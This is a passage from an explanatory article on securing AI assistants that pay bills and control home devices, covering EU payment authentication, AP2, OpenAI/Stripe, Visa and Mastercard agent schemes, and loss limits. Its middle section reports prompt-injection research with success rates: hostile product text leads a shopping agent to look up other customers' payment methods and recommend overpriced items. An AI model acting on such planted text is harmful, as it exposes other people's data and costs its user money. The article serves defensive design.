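EU law already requires this for many online payments. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), banks and other payment firms must check a payer's identity using at least two of three things: something the payer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The check produces a code that the bank accepts only once. Under a rule called dynamic linking, the bank must also show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both,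 so that changing either one invalidates it.

A bank could build such a code like this:

$$c = F_k(\text{payee},\ \text{amount},\ \text{nonce})$$

*F* is a cryptographic function, *k* is a secret key, and the nonce is a number used only once. Suppose the owner approves $150 for the plumber and the assistant then submits the payment with the stranger's account number. The bank recalculates the code for the stranger's account, gets a different result and rejects the payment. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, so this formula is only one option. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code. Britain's version of the rule is in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*.

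The regulation also requires banks to protect the information the payer sees, and to take extra precautions for approvals on a multi-purpose device such as a phone. Those precautions matter more with agents, because an assistant that can operate the owner's phone could tap "approve" itself unless the bank also asks for a fingerprint.

The regulation's exceptions are a useful guide to which payments an assistant could make without asking. A bank may skip the full check when the payee is on a list the payer has saved, but must apply it whenever the payer adds to or changes the list. If an assistant followed the same rule, a hostile email could make it send money only to people the payer had already chosen.

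The exception for small payments is riskier. A bank may skip the check for an online payment of up to €30 if earlier unchecked payments total no more than €100 or number no more than five in a row. Five payments of €30 total €150 and can go to anyone. The fake software site that Zscaler found asked agents for only $1 to $5, well within this exception. A household assistant should therefore need approval for every new payee, however small the payment.

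### Signed mandates in AP2

The EU rule assumes that a person has chosen the payee. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in 2025, covers purchases in which an agent chooses the payee. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment what the agent may pay.

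AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the following steps for a user who is present:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a description of the finished checkout.
2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed checkout, a short code that changes if anything in the checkout changes.
3. A "Trusted Surface" shows the user what she is approving and obtains the signatures. This screen must run on ordinary software, without a language model.
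4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, verifies the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
5. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate, and its payment processor takes the money.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If *H* is the hash function, the two mandates are valid together only when

$$h_{\text{checkout mandate}} = h_{\text{payment mandate}} = H(\text{signed checkout})$$

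A thief who steals a payment mandate can't use it for another purchase, because the hashes won't match. This works like dynamic linking but covers the whole cart as well as the payee and the amount.

A user who will be away signs "open" mandates in advance. These set limits, such as permitted payees or a maximum price, and contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its private key. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the purchase falls within the limits. A hijacked agent can still sign any purchase the limits allow, so the limits should be narrow.

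AP2 lets verifiers accept either the user's own digital credential or the signature of an agent provider they trust as proof of her approval. If the provider holds the key and signs for her, the merchant relies on it to have shown her the right screen and recorded her answer correctly.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. It treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the limits in the mandates to contain losses. Those limits only help if developers set them, and later tests showed that one of AP2's own sample agents doesn't set them.

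AP2 is still far from everyday use. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. They identified 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight high-risk in at least one arrangement. Support for real-time bank transfers was still only planned, so AP2 is a poor fit for a household that pays its plumber that way.

### Limited tokens from OpenAI, Stripe and the card networks

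The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, limits the payment credential itself. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant's payment processor or a card vault issues a single-use token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant to take the payment. The sample request in the protocol's *Delegate payment* restricts the token to one merchant and one checkout session, and sets a maximum amount and an expiry date.

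If the household assistant paid this way, a thief who stole the token couldn't use it at another shop or for a larger amount. But the sample request contains no signature from the user. The token shows that a platform asked for a payment within certain limits and that the processor agreed. The processor has to rely on the platform's claim that the user approved the payment.

According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's public FAQ, Stripe already supports the protocol, and OpenAI was the first to use it, for Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. The processor Checkout.com also offers these tokens, but its documentation, *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, labels the feature beta.

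Visa Intelligent Commerce adds a check on the user. She registers her card with an agent, and Visa issues a token for that agent to use. To approve an instruction to buy something, she uses a passkey, a private key usually stored on her phone and unlocked with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent then requests payment credentials for a particular merchant and amount. Visa compares this request with her instruction, and later compares the merchant's charge with the request. She can change or cancel the instruction.

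When a user registers a new device, her bank may ask for further proof of identity, and Visa's list of methods includes a code sent by email. An assistant that reads her email could read that code, so approval through the bank's own app would be safer.

Companies need Visa's approval before their agents can make real purchases, and they must register the agents' keys. A related system, described in Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, helps merchants distinguish approved agents from other bots, but a registered agent can still be deceived. The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* reports that a version designed to work with several protocols and card networks was being piloted with selected partners and was expected to become more widely available during 2026.

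Mastercard also issues tokens for agents, with controls on individual transactions. In March 2026 it introduced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, which creates a tamper-resistant record linking the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase. The parties to a dispute can use this record to check what she authorised (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). Mastercard published the specification and planned to build it into its Agent Pay service over the following months.

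In April 2026 Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys. The Alliance's payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will develop them into common specifications, so their details may still change.

| Scheme | What it can prove | Who holds the keys | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user approved this checkout, or limits that cover it | The user or the agent provider, plus the agent when she is away. The merchant signs the checkout | Version 0.2, under development at FIDO |
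| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The processor issued a token for this merchant and maximum amount | The processor or vault controls the token | Supported by Stripe, in beta at Checkout.com |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The user approved an instruction, and the charge matches it | Her device holds the passkey, and the agent company holds the agent's registered key | Open to approved companies, with some parts in a pilot |
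| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | The cardholder authorised the agent and gave these instructions | Not specified in Mastercard's announcement | Specification published, integration into Agent Pay planned |

### When the agent was deceived before the user signed

None of these schemes can prove that the agent gave the user good information. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early security test of AP2, pointed out that mandates protect the purchase but not the reasoning behind it. If a false product description persuades an agent to recommend the wrong shoes, the user may sign for them, and every later check will pass.

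In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) measured how easily this happens. They put hostile text in product descriptions and ran AP2's sample shopping agent on its default small Gemini models or their successors.

| What the text made the agent do | Success rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another customer's payment methods | 90% | 50 |
| Put together a cart that didn't match the listing or the request | 56% | 50 |
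| Choose a more expensive product because of a false claim | 73.3% | 90 |

The researchers had improved the wording over several rounds, and in the first round the attack on payment methods worked only 32% of the time. They also measured only what the agent did, not whether a person would have noticed the problem on the confirmation screen. An attentive buyer might spot a higher price there but would have much more trouble detecting a false claim she never saw.

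That false claim was also the hardest attack to train away, because it contained no instruction for a model to ignore. It succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time on 17 Google models and 41.1% of the time on GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5. Louck and colleagues also tried it on Google's consumer assistant, which resisted in all eight trials when they pasted the claim into the chat but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it read the same claim on a web page.

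The limits in AP2's mandates can stop some of this, but the sample agent for users who are present leaves them empty. Another sample agent, for users who are away, sets a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues applied those limits to the results of earlier attacks. The payee list would have stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a maximum set at the original price would have stopped all 534 inflated prices. But that maximum would have let through all 597 carts with an unwanted extra item, because the total hadn't changed.

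The researchers' own defence, A-VIP, records what the merchant displayed and compares the signed cart with that record. It rejects an item the merchant didn't show, a changed price or a payment to a different merchant. A separate mechanism stops the agent from naming another customer when it looks up payment methods. Neither check has to interpret the merchant's text, and neither blocked a legitimate purchase in the tests. Google accepted the payment-method flaw as a bug of moderate severity and was still working on a fix when the researchers wrote their paper.

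A-VIP's cart checks couldn't stop the false claim because the cart contained a real product at its displayed price. The researchers checked 68 of the resulting carts, and all of them passed. The defence could at best ask the user to confirm that she wanted the more expensive product.

The owner of the household assistant faces the same difficulty if she believes a false report that the plumber has changed banks. Once she approves the new account, dynamic linking won't stop the payment to the thief, because the account and amount match what she approved. The bank can help by labelling the account as new and showing the holder's name from banking records instead of from the assistant's message.

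### Grading commands to devices

Device commands need rules based on what could go wrong and whether the owner could reverse it. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, but nobody can undo a burglary. Opening and closing the same door may therefore need different rules.

| Command | What could go wrong | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Set the heating between 16 and 23°C | Discomfort or a higher bill | The assistant may do it alone |
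| Turn the heating off in winter | Burst pipes, danger to someone ill | Only at the thermostat |
| Lock the front door | Somebody is shut out | Allowed by voice, if the door still opens by hand from inside |
| Unlock the front door or open a window | An intruder gets in | Only with a key or the device's own app |
| Open the garage door | An intruder gets in | Only with the garage remote or a confirmation on the phone |
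| Close the garage door | The door hits a person or a car | Only if a sensor reverses the door |
| Start a machine | Serious injury | Only with a physical interlock and a person at the machine |

The thermostat is the easiest to protect. Software that the assistant can't edit can force every requested temperature into the permitted range:

$$T_{\text{set}} = \min\big(\max(T_{\text{requested}},\ 16),\ 23\big)$$

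If a calendar invitation tells the assistant to set the heating to 5°C, the thermostat will go no lower than 16°C.

The main smart-home platforms have long treated locking and unlocking differently. Amazon's Alexa can lock a door on request, but to unlock it the owner has to enable voice unlocking in the app and then say a PIN. Opening a garage door through Alexa also requires a PIN. Google lets device makers require a PIN or a spoken confirmation, while Apple generally requires the owner to authenticate on a device such as an iPhone before Siri unlocks a door. The details vary by lock and can change with a software update, so owners should test their own locks.

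A spoken PIN is better than no check, but a guest can overhear it and someone can play back a recording of it. Confirmation on a phone avoids both problems, as long as the phone shows which door will open and the assistant can't press the confirm button itself.

For machinery, the safeguard should work even if every computer in the building has been compromised. A physical interlock can do this. For example, a switch on a safety guard can cut power to the motor when someone opens the guard, so the motor won't start even if an agent repeatedly sends the command. Similarly, US safety rules have required new residential garage door openers since 1993 to reverse if something blocks the door. A software-only interlock is much weaker if the agent can edit its settings.

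### People approve out of habit

Human approval fails when people stop reading the requests, and browser warnings give an idea of how often this happens. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a website's encryption and about a third of Firefox's. They clicked through malware and phishing warnings less often, about a quarter of the time in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox.

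The two browsers had different users, and a browser warning differs from a payment request. Still, the range suggests that people heed some warnings and not others, and that a warning's design probably matters.

Frequent approval requests make a thief's request easier to miss. Suppose a household assistant makes 40 payments a month and asks the owner to approve each one. She sees 480 requests a year, nearly all of them harmless. If the assistant asks only about new payees and larger sums, she might see 36 a year and have more reason to read each one.

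Louck and colleagues tested a way to reduce unnecessary confirmation requests. Their defence asked for confirmation when the agent chose a product that cost more than the cheapest suitable one. In a test of 24 legitimate purchases where the more expensive product was the right choice, the defence asked about all 16 where the user hadn't stated a budget and none of the eight where the user had.

The researchers say that a stated budget removes the extra requests without weakening the protection, which seems too optimistic. Under their rule, a purchase within the budget needs no further confirmation, so an agent with a $400 budget could presumably be steered from a $200 product to a $349 one without the user knowing. A budget limits the loss, but the user still relies on the agent's judgement within it. The researchers also acknowledge that confirmation fails if the user approves automatically.

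A bad description can mislead even a careful person. If the assistant writes the approval request, it might ask the owner to approve "today's plumbing bill" without mentioning that the account is new. AP2 avoids this by keeping language models out of the Trusted Surface. A bank can do the same by filling in the payee, the amount and the account's history from its own records. The bank can still include the assistant's explanation, clearly labelled, but the owner shouldn't have to rely on it.

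### The household assistant with a $50 limit

In its original form, the household assistant could spend the whole $8,000 and unlock the front door because of one email. Its owner could now give it these rules:

- It may pay up to $50 in any 24 hours to saved payees without asking.
- Every other payment needs her confirmation in the bank's app, including any payment to a new payee.
- She can add payees or raise the limit only in that app, with her fingerprint.
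- It may lock the front door but has no tool to unlock it, by voice or any other route.
- It may set the heating only between 16 and 23°C.

The limit applies to any 24-hour period because a limit that resets at midnight would let the assistant spend $50 just before midnight and another $50 just after.

If *B* is the balance, *r* is the daily limit, *t* is the number of days before the owner notices and stops the payments, and *A* is the amount she approves by mistake, the loss is at most

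$$L_{\max} = \min(B,\ r\,t + A)$$

| What happens | Original assistant | With the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email fools the assistant, and the owner approves nothing | $8,000 | Nothing goes to the stranger |
| A saved payee is dishonest, and the owner notices after a week | $8,000 | $350 |
| A saved payee is dishonest, and the owner notices after 30 days | $8,000 | $1,500 |
| The owner approves a payment of $8,000 to a thief | $8,000 | $8,000 |

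In the first case, the email could still make the assistant pay a saved payee by mistake, up to $50 a day. The plumber would probably return the money. A dishonest payee would need 160 days to empty the account if nobody noticed.

The last row shows how much still depends on the owner. She could reduce the risk by setting a second limit, perhaps $1,000, on the payments the assistant can ask her to approve. For a larger payment, she would have to open the bank's app and start it herself.

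The rules also help when an attacker targets many households. In the earlier example, the attacker fooled 100 of 10,000 assistants with one email and took $800,000. Under the new rules, those 100 assistants would only be able to ask their owners for approval. If one owner in ten approved the full amount, the attacker would get $80,000. Any delay before the bank released the money could reduce that further.

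### Logs, cancellation and delayed payment

A log can help the company that runs the assistants stop the attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends monitoring for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keeping audit logs. If the log shows that 100 assistants asked to pay the same unfamiliar account in one morning, the company can block the account and warn the owners who haven't answered yet. The policy software should write the log, because a hijacked assistant could leave out its own mistakes.

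Logs also help settle disputes. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, from a related shopping protocol, explains that companies store mandates as evidence of the user's consent and may need to verify them months later. But this evidence could hurt an owner who was deceived, because it would show that she signed for the payment without showing the email that misled her. A useful log therefore also records which messages the assistant had read and what it told her.

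Refund rules depend on the payment method. AP2 provides evidence for disputes but leaves resolving them to others. OpenAI's specification makes the merchant and its processor responsible for refunds and chargebacks, which are card payments that a bank reverses after a complaint.

Cancellation limits *t* in the formula. The owner should be able to disconnect the assistant from the bank with one button, without cancelling her own card. Separate tokens for agents make this possible. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, so that a forgotten permission doesn't stay valid for months. Neither cancellation nor expiry recovers money that has already left the account.

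Delaying a payment gives the assistant's owner time to cancel it. A bank could hold the first payment to any new payee for 24 hours and notify her immediately. If she had approved a payment to her plumber's supposed new account without reading the details, she could still call him and find out that he hasn't changed banks. The notice has to go to her phone, since a hijacked assistant could hide an email from her. The delay would annoy a plumber who expects to be paid on the spot, but it would apply only to the first payment.
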